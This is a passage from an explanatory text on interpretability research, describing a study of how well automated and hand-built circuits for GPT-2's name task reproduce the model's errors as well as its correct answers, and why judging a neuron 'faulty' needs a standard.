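A circuit can also look convincing even though it explains only what the model does well. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for GPT-2's name task, one worked out by hand and three found by automated methods. For each circuit, they replaced activity in the rest of the model with average activity. The circuits matched the model's answers on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it answered correctly, but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong.

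Each prompt had only two names, so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the correct answer. GPT-2 chose the wrong name in about 0.9 per cent of the test prompts. A circuit that never made a mistake would therefore agree with the model about 99.1 per cent of the time and reproduce none of its errors.

The researchers traced many of the missing errors to parts of the model that the hand-built circuit had left out. They restored 63 of these parts, each the output of one attention head at one word position. On new prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75 per cent of the model's errors, up from 14 per cent, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reproduced at most 41 per cent of the errors.

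Some of these errors depended on a word that should have been irrelevant. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, for example, the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from "bone" with information from "snack". Such substitutions produced the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. An inspector who relied on the original circuit would have found a sensible procedure for choosing names and missed the influence of the object being given.

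Circuits don't always reproduce correct answers more often than errors. In a task that involved completing code documentation, one automated circuit reproduced 69 per cent of the model's errors and 66 per cent of its correct answers. In some multiple-choice tasks, the gap shrank when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similarly narrow margin. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors a necessary test of a circuit, but not a sufficient one. A circuit could give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

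### What a part should do

Even a complete and correct account of a system's internals describes only what its parts do, not what they should do. Phan and colleagues had a clear standard for the errors they inserted, because 3 + 4 = 6 is false regardless of what the model does. They had no such standard for the pattern of activity their probe found. The pattern was unusual compared with ordinary runs, but it accompanied right answers, and strengthening it helped the models recover from errors.

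The counterweights raise the same difficulty. Many of them push against the correct verdict in a model that is working normally, but they may be useful if they stop the model from becoming too confident. Unlike the car's sensor, a neuron that acquired its role in training has no maker's specification, so an inspector who calls it faulty has to justify the standard used to judge it as well as the measurement.
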